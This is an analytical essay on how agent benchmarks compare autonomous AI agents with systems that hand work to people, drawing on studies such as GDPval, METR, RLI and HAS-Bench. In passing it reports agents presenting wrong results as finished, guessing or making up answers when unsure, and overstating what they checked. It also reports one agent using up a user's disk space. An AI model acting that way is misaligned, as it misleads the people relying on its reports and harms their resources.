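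To be accepted, a draft also has to beat the expert's own work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and in 23% the new raters preferred the model's version. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest unchanged, they would work roughly 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5, although some of the work would be weaker.

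Lijo calculates how much the estimated speed-up depends on the assumption that the expert redoes every rejected task from scratch. If repairing a rejected draft can take anywhere from no time to the full 404 minutes, the speed-up from a single attempt by GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56. It can't be higher even if repairs take no time, because the expert still has to review every draft. If the average repair took half as long as starting over, the speed-up would be about 1.7. GDPval doesn't measure repair time, so its estimate can't show where in this range a real team would fall.

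The estimate also assumes that the expert notices every draft that needs redoing, and Patwardhan and colleagues say that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Code that passes and still needs work

In METR's August 2025 study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

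Only four of the 15 submissions passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One had an error in its core logic that the developers' tests missed. The failing submissions had most of these problems at similar rates, so the reviewers could infer little about the rest of the work from a passing result.

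METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 submissions that failed. Compared with 1.3 hours from scratch, the finishing value is about 0.67 for the passing submissions and 0.39 for the failing ones. End-to-end scoring gives them 1 and 0, which partly reflects a real difference but overstates the value of the passing submissions and gives no credit for a good deal of useful work in the failing ones.

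METR calls its repair estimates very rough. Reviewers made them by comparing each submission with the finished human version, and a maintainer who didn't yet know the solution would probably take longer. The results also may not hold for other projects or agents, because the two projects have unusually high standards and METR used a basic agent with a model from early 2025.

A larger follow-up had a similar result. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the submissions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late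 2025, so the share may differ for current agents.

METR doesn't take this as proof of a basic limit on ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. Excluding people from a benchmark therefore disadvantages autonomous agents too. The tests would miss the same faults in code from a bounded system, so the finding alone doesn't favour either design.

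Maintainers may have been applying rules the agents had never seen. *SWE-Gate* (2026) addresses this by taking constraints from real code reviews, including them in the task, and checking them separately from whether the code works. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (about a third) broke at least one constraint.

### Honest stops and confident mistakes

End-to-end scoring gives zero both to an agent that reports it can't complete a task and to one that submits a wrong result as finished. One OSWorld task is to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine, but Dong and colleagues found that the machine has no battery data. The only honest answer is to say so, but an agent that did would fail, as would one that made up a number.

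If two systems each complete 60 of 100 tasks, both score 60%, even if the first marks the other 40 as unfinished and the second presents all 100 as done. The first system's user knows which 40 tasks are left, while the second's has to check all 100 results to find the bad ones, or else pass some of them on.

Partial credit doesn't solve this, because most checkpoints test the state of files and applications, not what the agent claimed about them. It can even reward an agent for continuing when it should stop. During a run in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space was left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and used up the remaining storage. Stopping to report the shortage would have been better for the user, but it could easily have left more checkpoints unmet. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports.

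End-to-end scoring also gives an unsure agent no reason to stop. An agent that stops scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score if there is any chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks in *HiL-Bench* by guessing when it was unsure.

Finishing values lead to a different decision. Return to the four-hour task at the point where 30 minutes of work remain. A handover here is worth 0.875. If the agent goes on and succeeds, the value is 1 (ignoring the time a person spends on review). If it goes on and fails, suppose it leaves the five-hour repair, worth −0.25. With a probability of success p, going on is better only if:

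p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.25) > 0.875

An agent should continue only if p, its chance of success, is above 90%. An agent that is 80% sure should hand the work over, but end-to-end scoring would reward it for continuing.

If a benchmark gives credit for stopping, an agent could exploit it by giving up on everything difficult. Finishing value limits this, since an agent that stops at once leaves the whole task undone and scores zero, or perhaps slightly less because someone has to read its message. However, somebody has to measure or estimate the time to finish, which takes far more work than running a test.

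Two cheaper approaches score what the agent says about its work. In *sudo L7* (2026), a software benchmark, a model grades the transcript and final report as well as the code, using criteria written for each task. An agent whose code works can still fail if it overstated what it had checked or didn't mention a hazard. In some tasks, the agent shouldn't write any code, so it can pass by declining to. The results depend on how reliably the grading model applies the criteria.

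The other approach is to ask for a confidence level. In one prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to mention any part of the task it couldn't solve and to end by rating its confidence from 0 to 100. Their win rate doesn't use that number, but a benchmark could penalise its squared error. The penalty for a wrong result would then be 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

The right penalty for a confident mistake depends on how much harm it does later, which varies too much between jobs for one fixed penalty. Lijo reports the break-even point instead of setting a penalty. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

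## How scoring rules become a measured gap

Suppose a manager is choosing between an autonomous agent and a bounded system for a team that can spend some time helping whichever one it gets. The only benchmark scores available come from runs without human help. The difference between the two scores is the measured gap, and it applies to this team only if help would raise both scores by the same amount.

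### The error in the measured gap

A is the autonomous agent and B is the bounded system. The human budget, h, is the amount of a person's time, or the number of interventions, allowed per task. S_A(h) and S_B(h) are the percentages of tasks that end with a correct result under that budget, whether the person or the system did the last step. When h is above zero, these are team scores for the person and the system together.

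The benchmark gives:

Measured gap = S_A(0) − S_B(0)

The manager needs:

Gap in use = S_A(h) − S_B(h)

Subtracting the gap in use from the measured gap, and grouping the terms by system, gives the error:

Error = [S_B(h) − S_B(0)] − [S_A(h) − S_A(0)]

Each bracket is what a person adds to one system's results. Forbidding help therefore biases the comparison against B only if a person adds more to B's results than to A's. Showing that people improve B's results isn't enough, since they may improve A's just as much.

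B often has more to gain from a person's help simply because it fails more often alone. If a person rescues the same share r of each system's failures, the error is r times the measured gap. With r at 40%, a 25-point lead shrinks to 15 points. The same would happen with two autonomous agents of unequal ability, so a gap that narrows when people help is not by itself evidence that handovers work. B can overtake A only if a person rescues a larger share of B's failures than of A's.

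### An invented example with 100 tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 tasks, A solves 60 alone and returns 40 wrong results that look finished. B solves 35, hands over 45 in usable form, and returns 20 wrong results that look finished. The measured gap is 25 points in A's favour.

A person then corrects 10 of A's silent failures and completes 36 of the tasks B handed over. A ends with 70 correct results and B with 71, so A's 25-point lead becomes a 1-point deficit. The gap measured without the person was therefore off by 26 points (36 − 10).

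This result depends heavily on the assumption that the person rescues 10 of A's failures. If the person rescues 30 instead, A ends with 90 and leads by 19. The measured gap still overstates A's lead by 6 points, but a manager who relied on it would pick the right system.

A fair comparison of these outcomes has to count the person's time. A's failures look finished, so the person has to find them first. Suppose checking a result takes 6 minutes, repairing a wrong one takes 30, and the person picks results at random and never misses an error. Since 40 of A's 100 results are wrong, finding one takes 2.5 checks on average, or 15 minutes, and each rescue takes 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. The person doesn't have to search for B's handovers. Suppose each takes 10 minutes of work and four out of five succeed.

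| Human minutes for all 100 tasks | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 35 | A by 25 |
| 450 | 70 | 71 | B by 1 |
| 1,350 | 90 | 90 | None |

With 450 minutes, A's helper can check 25 results and repair the 10 wrong ones, while B's helper works through all 45 handovers. Rescuing 30 of A's failures takes 1,350 minutes. A's 19-point lead therefore came from giving A three times as much help. With the same 1,350 minutes, B's helper has 900 left after the handovers, enough to check the 55 results that look finished (330 minutes) and repair 19 of the 20 wrong ones (570 minutes). This brings B to 90 as well.

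The tie depends on the assumption that a handover takes 10 minutes. If it takes 30, the same as a repair, the 45 handovers use up all 1,350 minutes and A leads by 90 to 71. With only 450 minutes, A leads by 70 to 47. So B needs handovers that are quick to complete, which is what finishing value measures.

The example also assumes that A's helper knows how much checking A needs. Lijo tested the effect of misjudging this, using an AI reviewer to check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was given the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave it one-tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single model as the reviewer, so it doesn't directly show what people would do. If people behave similarly, a user who trusts A too much will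 rescue few of its silent failures, however many minutes are available.

### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The table applies the formula to other invented cases. A positive error means the measured gap overstates A's lead, and a negative error means the gap understates it.

| Case | Alone (A, B) | Added by a person (A, B) | Measured gap | Gap in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 60, 35 | 20, 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
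| A gains more | 60, 35 | 30, 15 | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| The person harms B | 60, 35 | 0, −5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Nobody is available | 60, 35 | 0, 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both near the ceiling | 98, 95 | 1, 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only A near the ceiling | 97, 60 | 2, 36 | 37 | 3 | 34 |

A could well gain more than B if A's failures are easy to spot. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on freelance projects and found corrupted files in 17.6% of the deliverables and missing or cut-off parts in 35.7%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. These faults are obvious, although some would take a long time to repair. B, meanwhile, might stop mostly at points where the user can't help either, for instance because nobody on the team has the password.

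A person can also make the result worse by giving a wrong answer, rejecting a correct action or spoiling finished work, and human–AI teams sometimes perform worse than one of the two would alone. A system that consults its user often is more exposed to these mistakes. When they lower its performance, a benchmark without people makes the system look better than it will be in use.

If nobody is available, as in a job that runs overnight and sends its output straight to customers, h is zero and the measured gap is correct. B's 45 handovers are then worth nothing, and A delivers 25 more correct results than B. But A also delivers 40 wrong results, compared with B's 20, so the better choice still depends on how much harm a wrong result does.

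However, fully unattended use is a demanding standard. In a worked example, Lijo assumes that an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 hours to deal with if undetected. Skipping the check then saves time only if fewer than about 0.85% of results are wrong. To show that with 95% confidence, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no failures. An agent like A, with 40 wrong results in 100, is far above this error rate. Most teams that use such an agent will have a human budget, even if they use it all for checking.

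When two systems score near the maximum, a person can add little to either score. If A scores 98 out of 100 and B scores 95, a person's help can raise A by at most 2 points and B by at most 5, so the measured gap is off by at most 5 points unless the person lowers a score. If only A is near the maximum, the measured gap can be badly wrong, but help can't put B ahead by more than the few points A is short of 100.

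### Set-ups tuned for autonomous agents

So far the formula treats S_A(0) and S_B(0) as known, but a score also depends on the harness and the prompt, even when nobody helps. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, studied this problem in an agent testing exercise with its Singapore counterpart, after earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method can greatly affect results. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told the model to turn its files into images and look for formatting errors. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%.

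Suppose the set-up costs A u_A points, compared with a set-up that suits it, and costs B u_B points. The reported gap then contains a second error:

Set-up error = u_B − u_A

If A loses 2 points and B loses 8, the reported lead is 6 points too large before anyone has helped either system.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) shows how such a difference can arise. Mazeika and colleagues tuned their prompts and tools to measure the best each agent could do. Their basic prompt includes the sentence "Do not ask any questions." This instruction doesn't hurt an agent built to work alone, but it disables part of a system built to ask questions. The team also ran GPT-5 in two environments and put the better result, 1.7% against 0.8%, in the main ranking. The gap between those results is about two projects out of 240, so it could be chance.

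Later runs gave the agents much more support. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents July 2026 results for agents that could each work for up to 24 hours in a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A separate AI critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and asked for revisions, as a demanding client would. The critic substitutes for a client's review of an autonomous agent's work, but a system designed to consult its client would need a substitute that could answer questions about what the client wants.

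The support makes it harder to tell how much of the recent progress is due to the models. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, while both the models and the set-up changed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the first runs probably understated what the models could do, because of a one-hour limit and missing software. But it also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the evaluators had fixed much of this. Better tools were therefore not enough to give that model a high score, although its run doesn't show what the critic contributed later.

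Set-up errors can also favour a system that stops. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted an empty response to these impossible tasks as a success. As a result, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The automatic reply in OpenHands can also raise B's score, by prompting it to exceed limits it would respect in use. Because set-up errors can raise or lower a score, their direction has to be checked for each benchmark.

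### The case for a benchmark of automation

Builders of automation benchmarks can reply that none of this is a fault, because they set out to answer a different question. Scale AI, which developed RLI with the Center for AI Safety, introduced it as a view of what agents "can actually do on their own". That question excludes human help by definition, so leaving people out introduces no error. B's 45 handovers count as failures because each still needs a worker. Letting a person help would make the measurement less useful, since a good designer can make almost any draft acceptable, and the score would then depend mainly on the designer.

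RLI is a serious attempt to answer this question. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers and collected 240 projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and were worth about $144,000 in total. An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every pass. They also re-examined a sample of 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected deliverables.

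The strict standard also suits the freelance market. A client who commissions a ring design doesn't usually pay for an unfinished one. An economist estimating how much freelance work could disappear needs to know how many projects require no freelancer, which a team score can't show. A low automation rate for a bounded system accurately reflects how little it automates.

This argument is right, so the error lies in applying the score to a team with time to help. But a person still has to find the agent's acceptable work. In RLI's data, an automation rate of 15.8% corresponds to 38 acceptable deliverables out of 240. Evaluators in the 2025 runs took 11.4 minutes on average to judge one deliverable, so one person would need about 46 hours to check all 240, or 72 minutes for each acceptable one. This is still far less than a freelancer would need, so the agent could save a lot of work. A real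 client, however, would have no finished human version for comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the work improves.

The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this checking. The judge's developers had adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier AI models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one example from the project materials, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover that it was malformed.

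Another of RLI's measures, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects when each is done by the cheapest method. The formula allows only a complete human deliverable or a complete AI deliverable, and it treats the cost of a failed AI attempt as infinite. Suppose that a project costs $200 from a freelancer, and that a freelancer could finish a failed AI draft for $80. The average AI deliverable in the 2025 runs cost $2.34, so the total would be about $82, a saving of 59%. Autoflation counts this saving as zero. It also leaves out the cost of finding out which AI deliverables are acceptable, which makes savings look larger. Autoflation is a reasonable measure of savings from full automation, but a poor estimate of what a client could save.

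### Which claims a score supports

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Most of these benchmarks did not test agents, so the percentages may not apply to newer agent benchmarks. The review is still useful here because it treats validity as a relation between a score and a claim, which means the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

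If the grader is good and the set-up is suitable, scores from autonomous runs are good evidence that system A completes more projects alone than system B, because that is close to what the runs measure.

A stronger claim is that A has the more capable model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. One can test this by keeping the model and tools fixed and changing only the user's role, as in the five sketches by Feng and colleagues. If the version that needs the user's approval scores lower in an autonomous run than the version that doesn't, the difference can't be due to the model.

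Zhu and colleagues ask for "task validity", which means that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets. If that capability is finishing a repair alone, the benchmark is right to fail a system that stops for permission. But if the capability is repairing software, the task is invalid for this system, which may be able to make the repair and still fail.

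The manager claims that A will get more done than B with the team's help. Whether an autonomous score supports that claim depends on its predictive validity, which is how well a test predicts performance in another setting. The score could support it if it ranked systems in the same order as their team scores. That is plausible for agents of similar design, since the order stays the same when people rescue an equal share of each agent's failures. It is much less certain when one system hands over its unfinished work and the other presents everything as done.

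Brand and Burnham expect progress on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, to come with real usefulness. They think high scores would mean people delegating more to AI and spending more time planning and checking, rather than whole professions being automated end to end. Their reasoning is mostly about models that improve over time, and doesn't show that the scores can rank an autonomous agent against a bounded system.

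They also point out that all three benchmarks give a single fixed prompt, whereas people at work go back and forth to settle goals and get feedback. RLI leaves out projects that require teamwork or interaction with the client. Its developers also asked the freelancers for clarifications and missing material, so some questions had been answered before any agent saw the brief. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the prompts, cutting them to 42% of their original length. Scores from complete briefs may therefore overstate how well even a fully autonomous agent would do on work that starts with a vague request.

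### Leaderboards and product claims

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page that ranks agents on the benchmark, separately defines the automation rate, describes how evaluators judge the work, and lists direct client interaction among the exclusions. The ranking is less clear because it mixes products such as Manus with bare model names and doesn't show how far each system's developers meant a user to take part.

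It also gives no confidence intervals. In the July 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 8.33% and GPT-5.5 scores 6.25%, a difference of five projects out of 240. That difference is too small to establish which model is better even at working alone. The omission is common, since only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

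People tend to drop the qualifications as they repeat the result. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, correctly explained that RLI tests whether systems can do projects "in a fully end-to-end way". The headline of The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* turns a share of 240 selected projects into a share of all freelance jobs, though the article itself describes the sample. RLI covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the platform that supplied most of the projects. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* used the original 2.5% to say that agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. RLI did not test whether a freelancer could have worked faster with the agents' drafts, though a reader could easily conclude from the 97% figure that the agents were of no use on those tasks.

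Mistaken inferences can also make AI look too good. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write that developers have long based claims about real-world performance on benchmark scores. They treat two questions as complementary: whether an agent can automate a task, and whether it can improve a person's work. They warn that answering the first won't show how people can work better with agents.

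Lijo points out that OpenAI's announcement of GDPval said frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper gives a similar figure of 90 for GPT-5, calculated by dividing the expert's working time by the model's running time. When the time spent on review and redoing work is included, the speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. An office that planned its staffing around the figure of 100 would overestimate the speed-up by a factor of at least 70.

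## The same tasks run with and without a person

Researchers can measure how much a person adds to a system's score by running the same tasks with and without the person's help. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this or something close to it. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so by late 2026 their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The differences between scores with and without help are more useful, but only if the help was the only thing that changed, and none of the five studies fully meets that condition.

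### Taking over in the browser

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on a web page. The agent shows its next action and the reason for it. If the person does nothing for five seconds, the extension carries the action out. The person can also reject the action, do some steps by hand and then give control back. The extension adds those steps to the agent's history so the agent can continue from there. In one example, the agent opened a site's list of forums but couldn't find the one called "space". A person opened that forum, and the agent then found the right post and its comments.

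The researchers picked 27 WebArena tasks of varying difficulty. Three of the researchers ran the tasks with the agent working alone, and again with the option to step in. They also recorded how well people did without any agent.

| Set-up | Success | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task | Human share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 15.2% |
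| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 46.5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | 100% |

With GPT-4o, the success rate nearly doubled even though people took only about one step in seven. They usually intervened when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

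The GPT-4o team's 6-point lead over people working alone is less certain. If all three researchers did every task in both modes, it amounts to about 5 runs out of 81. The reduction in effort is much clearer, since people took 1.14 steps per task with the agent and 9.93 alone.

Llama's score rose by 77 points with a person's help, more than GPT-4o's, but the team still did worse than people without an agent. The agent took the final step in only 5% of the tasks. Most of Llama's gain therefore reflects what the people could do by themselves. A weak agent can show a large gain because its helper can do the whole task, so the person's own score should be reported alongside the team score.

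Step counts also leave out the time people spend watching. Someone who lets six suggestions pass may spend half a minute reading them, which counts as zero steps.

The three helpers had built the tool, and they did the same tasks in more than one mode, so they may have remembered how to do a task from an earlier attempt. The agent marked its own runs as finished or failed, and the helpers could change the mark. The gain might have been smaller with new users and an independent grader.

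### Help from someone who knows the answer

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the helpers. The Magentic-UI system is a bounded version of Magentic-One, an autonomous team of agents that the same Microsoft group built earlier. Users can edit the plan before work starts, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to undo. The system can ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try its other agents first.

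To test the system alone, the researchers removed the user and had the software accept every plan and action automatically. It solved 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA's validation set. This was within the margin of error of the score for Magentic-One, a related autonomous system, running on the same model, GPT-4o.

The researchers then added one of two simulated users. The first ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o. The second ran on GPT-4o but had the human-written solution plan that comes with each GAIA task. Both simulated users could comment on the system's plan, respond to requests for help, and supply a final answer if the system didn't give one.

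| Helper | Accuracy | Tasks solved (of 162) | Tasks in which the system asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 49 | None |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 69 | 4.3% |
| Same model with side information | 51.9% | 84 | 10% |

The system solved 35 more tasks with the helper that had side information, but it asked for help in only about 16 tasks. So at least about 19 of the extra successes must have come from the helper's comments on the plan, final answers the helper supplied, or chance differences between runs.

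The helper supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. This is a serious problem because GAIA's solution plans often contain the correct answer, so the helper could have read it out. The researchers had tuned its prompt to prevent that, but it still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the system answered itself, or about 8. The total of 37 tasks is slightly more than the gain of 35. It is unlikely that all 37 were correct and would otherwise have failed, but the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out. A better measure of collaboration would count only the system's own answers and exclude those the helper had revealed.

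The stronger-model helper had no solution plan to leak, so its gain of 20 tasks may come from o4-mini being better than GPT-4o at this kind of work. On GAIA's separate test set, Magentic-UI running on o4-mini scored 42.5% with no helper, almost the same as the 42.6% it reached here with GPT-4o agents and an o4-mini helper. The two sets contain different tasks, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. Still, a developer with access to the better model might do just as well by using it for the agents.

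Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users can also be less careful than simulated ones. In the researchers' sessions with 12 people, one participant noticed the system was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and accepted the result anyway.

### Rescued tasks and broken tasks

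HAS-Bench, from July 2026, covers more kinds of work. Wu and colleagues adapted 397 tasks from existing benchmarks: 115 in coding, 100 in telecom support, 94 in retail, 31 in airline bookings, 30 in research and 27 in bargaining. Each of five models attempted every task once under full automation and once in equal partnership, where the agent exchanges questions, comments and approvals with a person played by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also the judge.

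Working with a person raised the pass rate by an average of 8.4 points across models and domains. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.2. GPT-4.1 improved most on the research tasks, where its pass rate rose from 13.3% (4 tasks) to 66.7% (20 tasks).

The researchers also report a rescue rate:

Rescue rate = tasks that failed alone but passed with a person / tasks that failed alone

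On the research tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 26 alone and passed 17 of those with a person, a rescue rate of 65.4%. Adding 17 to the original 4 would make 21, but it passed only 20. One task that it had solved alone must have failed once a person was involved. The rescue rate leaves out such losses, so the full sum is:

Passed with a person = passed alone + rescued − broken

The difference matters most in the airline tasks. GPT-4.1 passed 5 of the 31 alone. With a person, it passed 2 of the 26 it had failed alone, a rescue rate of 7.7%, but its total fell to 3, so it must have lost 4 of its 5 original successes. A rescue rate can't go below zero, so it can look mildly encouraging even when working with a person lowers the total.

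Some rescues would also happen without any help. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve half of its failed tasks if someone ran it again. Wu and colleagues used the most repeatable setting for the models, which should make such lucky rescues less common. A second unaided run would show how many still occurred.

#### Agents that could not use the help

With a person's help, Llama 3.1 8B passed only 0.5% of the tasks it had failed alone. In Llama's coding runs, the person took 41% of the steps, but the agent produced a usable output in only 36% of tasks. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 87% of tasks but hardly involved the person, and it passed none of the 30 tasks with or without help. It could use help in coding, where it gained 26 points.

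#### Tasks that need a person by construction

In the retail, telecom and airline tasks, the user has information that the agent needs, so removing the user removes part of the task description and puts the autonomous run at a disadvantage. Bargaining makes even less sense without the other parties. Wu and colleagues recognise this and leave all four domains out of a later experiment on levels of participation, but the 8.4-point average includes them.

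The four domains other than coding and research lower the average gain. Across the five models, the mean gain is 5.4 points in those four domains and 14.2 points in coding and research. Many service tasks were too hard even with the user present: GPT-4.1 passed only 9% of the telecom tasks with a person.

The researchers adapted the coding and research tasks to make human participation matter, partly by deciding what the person would know and what the agent could learn only by interacting. The gain therefore applies to tasks where a person has something to contribute, and it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

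The safety results have the same limitation. On 35 tasks that required authorisation, partnership raised the share of safe runs by 26.9 percentage points on average. A run counts as safe if the agent takes no protected action without approval. Under full automation, nobody can give approval, so the agent can stay safe only by not taking the action.

#### More initiative from the person

With GPT-4.1, the researchers also tried a version in which the person volunteers prepared information at a fixed point in the run. In coding, the pass rate rose from 52.2% in equal partnership to 63.5%, and in research it rose from 66.7% to 70.0%. Most of the benefit was in coding, where 19 tasks that had failed in equal partnership now passed and 6 that had passed now failed. In research, the counts were 8 and 7. When the information did harm, it came too early or distracted the agent with things it didn't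 need.

The person's behavior also affects the score. Wu and colleagues varied the simulated person's manner while keeping the task and the person's information the same. This changed GPT-4.1's pass rate by up to 21.8 points in coding and 33.4 points in research. The largest change in coding was greater than the 13 points GPT-4.1 gained there from having a partner at all.

All five models were over a year old when the results came out. A stronger model would leave fewer failures for a person to fix, but Llama's results suggest that it might also make better use of help. The gain for current models could therefore be larger or smaller.

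### Feedback or a second chance

UpBench used human experts instead of simulated ones. After an agent failed a freelance job, a freelancer commented on each criterion but didn't edit the work, and the agent could then submit a revised version. The table shows Yi and colleagues' results after one round of feedback on the 322 jobs.

| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback | Extra jobs | Rescue rate |
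|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 | 19.0% |

These rescue rates include only the failed jobs that an agent got to retry. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 194 jobs at first, so its 37 extra completions are 19% of all its failures. The share is about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% for GPT-5.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group of agents that tried again without feedback. The extra completions therefore reflect both the comments and the second attempt. An agent told only that its work had failed might also have caught a missing file or a wrong word count.

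The comments were also unusually precise, because freelancers wrote them using the same rubric that decided whether the revised version passed. An agent could learn exactly which requirement it had missed, whereas clients rarely have such a list ready. The researchers also didn't measure how well graders agreed with each other, and a lenient second grading could turn a borderline failure into a pass.

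Other features of the design probably reduced the gain. The agents had no web access and only basic tools. The freelancers could describe a fault but not fix it, even if the fix would have taken a minute. UpBench therefore measures the value of feedback but does not test handovers.

Yi and colleagues also work out when feedback is worth paying for. They define the expected value of a method as its success rate times the value of the finished job, minus its cost. Feedback then breaks even at this job value:

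Break-even value = extra cost / increase in success rate

If a round of feedback costs an extra $10 per job on average, Claude Sonnet 4's 11.5-point increase justifies it for jobs worth more than about $87. With GPT-5's 14-point increase, the threshold is about $71. The formula treats a failed job as worth nothing. If a bad deliverable can do damage, feedback may pay off for less valuable jobs too, provided the reviewer catches the fault.

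### Tasks chosen because agents fail them

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested people alone, people with an AI system, and the AI system alone. The 45 participants were computing students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with a limit of one hour per task. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and used each problem equally often in both conditions.

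The tasks came from 45 templates. Instances of the same template share an underlying problem but differ in details such as the size of the data, the company in the story and the function names. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, also attempted 450 instances without a person. In another condition, a researcher stepped in only for certain procedural failures and gave no help with the logic.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Average share of tests passed |
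|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 19.2% |
| Copilot with procedural help | 13 of 450 | 2.89% | 30.1% |
| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 33.5% |
| People with Copilot | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 50.3% |

The comparison between people alone and people with Copilot is the best controlled in the five studies. The same participants worked in both conditions, and hidden tests graded the results. With Copilot, they succeeded 11 more times in 90 attempts, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.007 in a paired test). The gain was largest on the hard tasks, where successes rose from 2 to 7 in 30 attempts. Average time also fell from 53 minutes to 47, with every failure counted as a full hour.

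That comparison measures what Copilot adds to a person, while the gap between 0.67% and 31.11% depends on what a person adds to Copilot. Luo and colleagues had selected the tasks in a way that made a large gap likely, so it is weaker evidence of a very large contribution than it seems.

#### The acceptance rule

Before accepting a template, the researchers had a widely used commercial model try 20 instances of it, and they rejected the template if the model solved more than one (5%). Several leading coding models then tried 10 instances each, and the researchers rejected the template if any of those models solved more than one (10%). The near-zero score for models working alone was therefore a condition for including a task in the benchmark.

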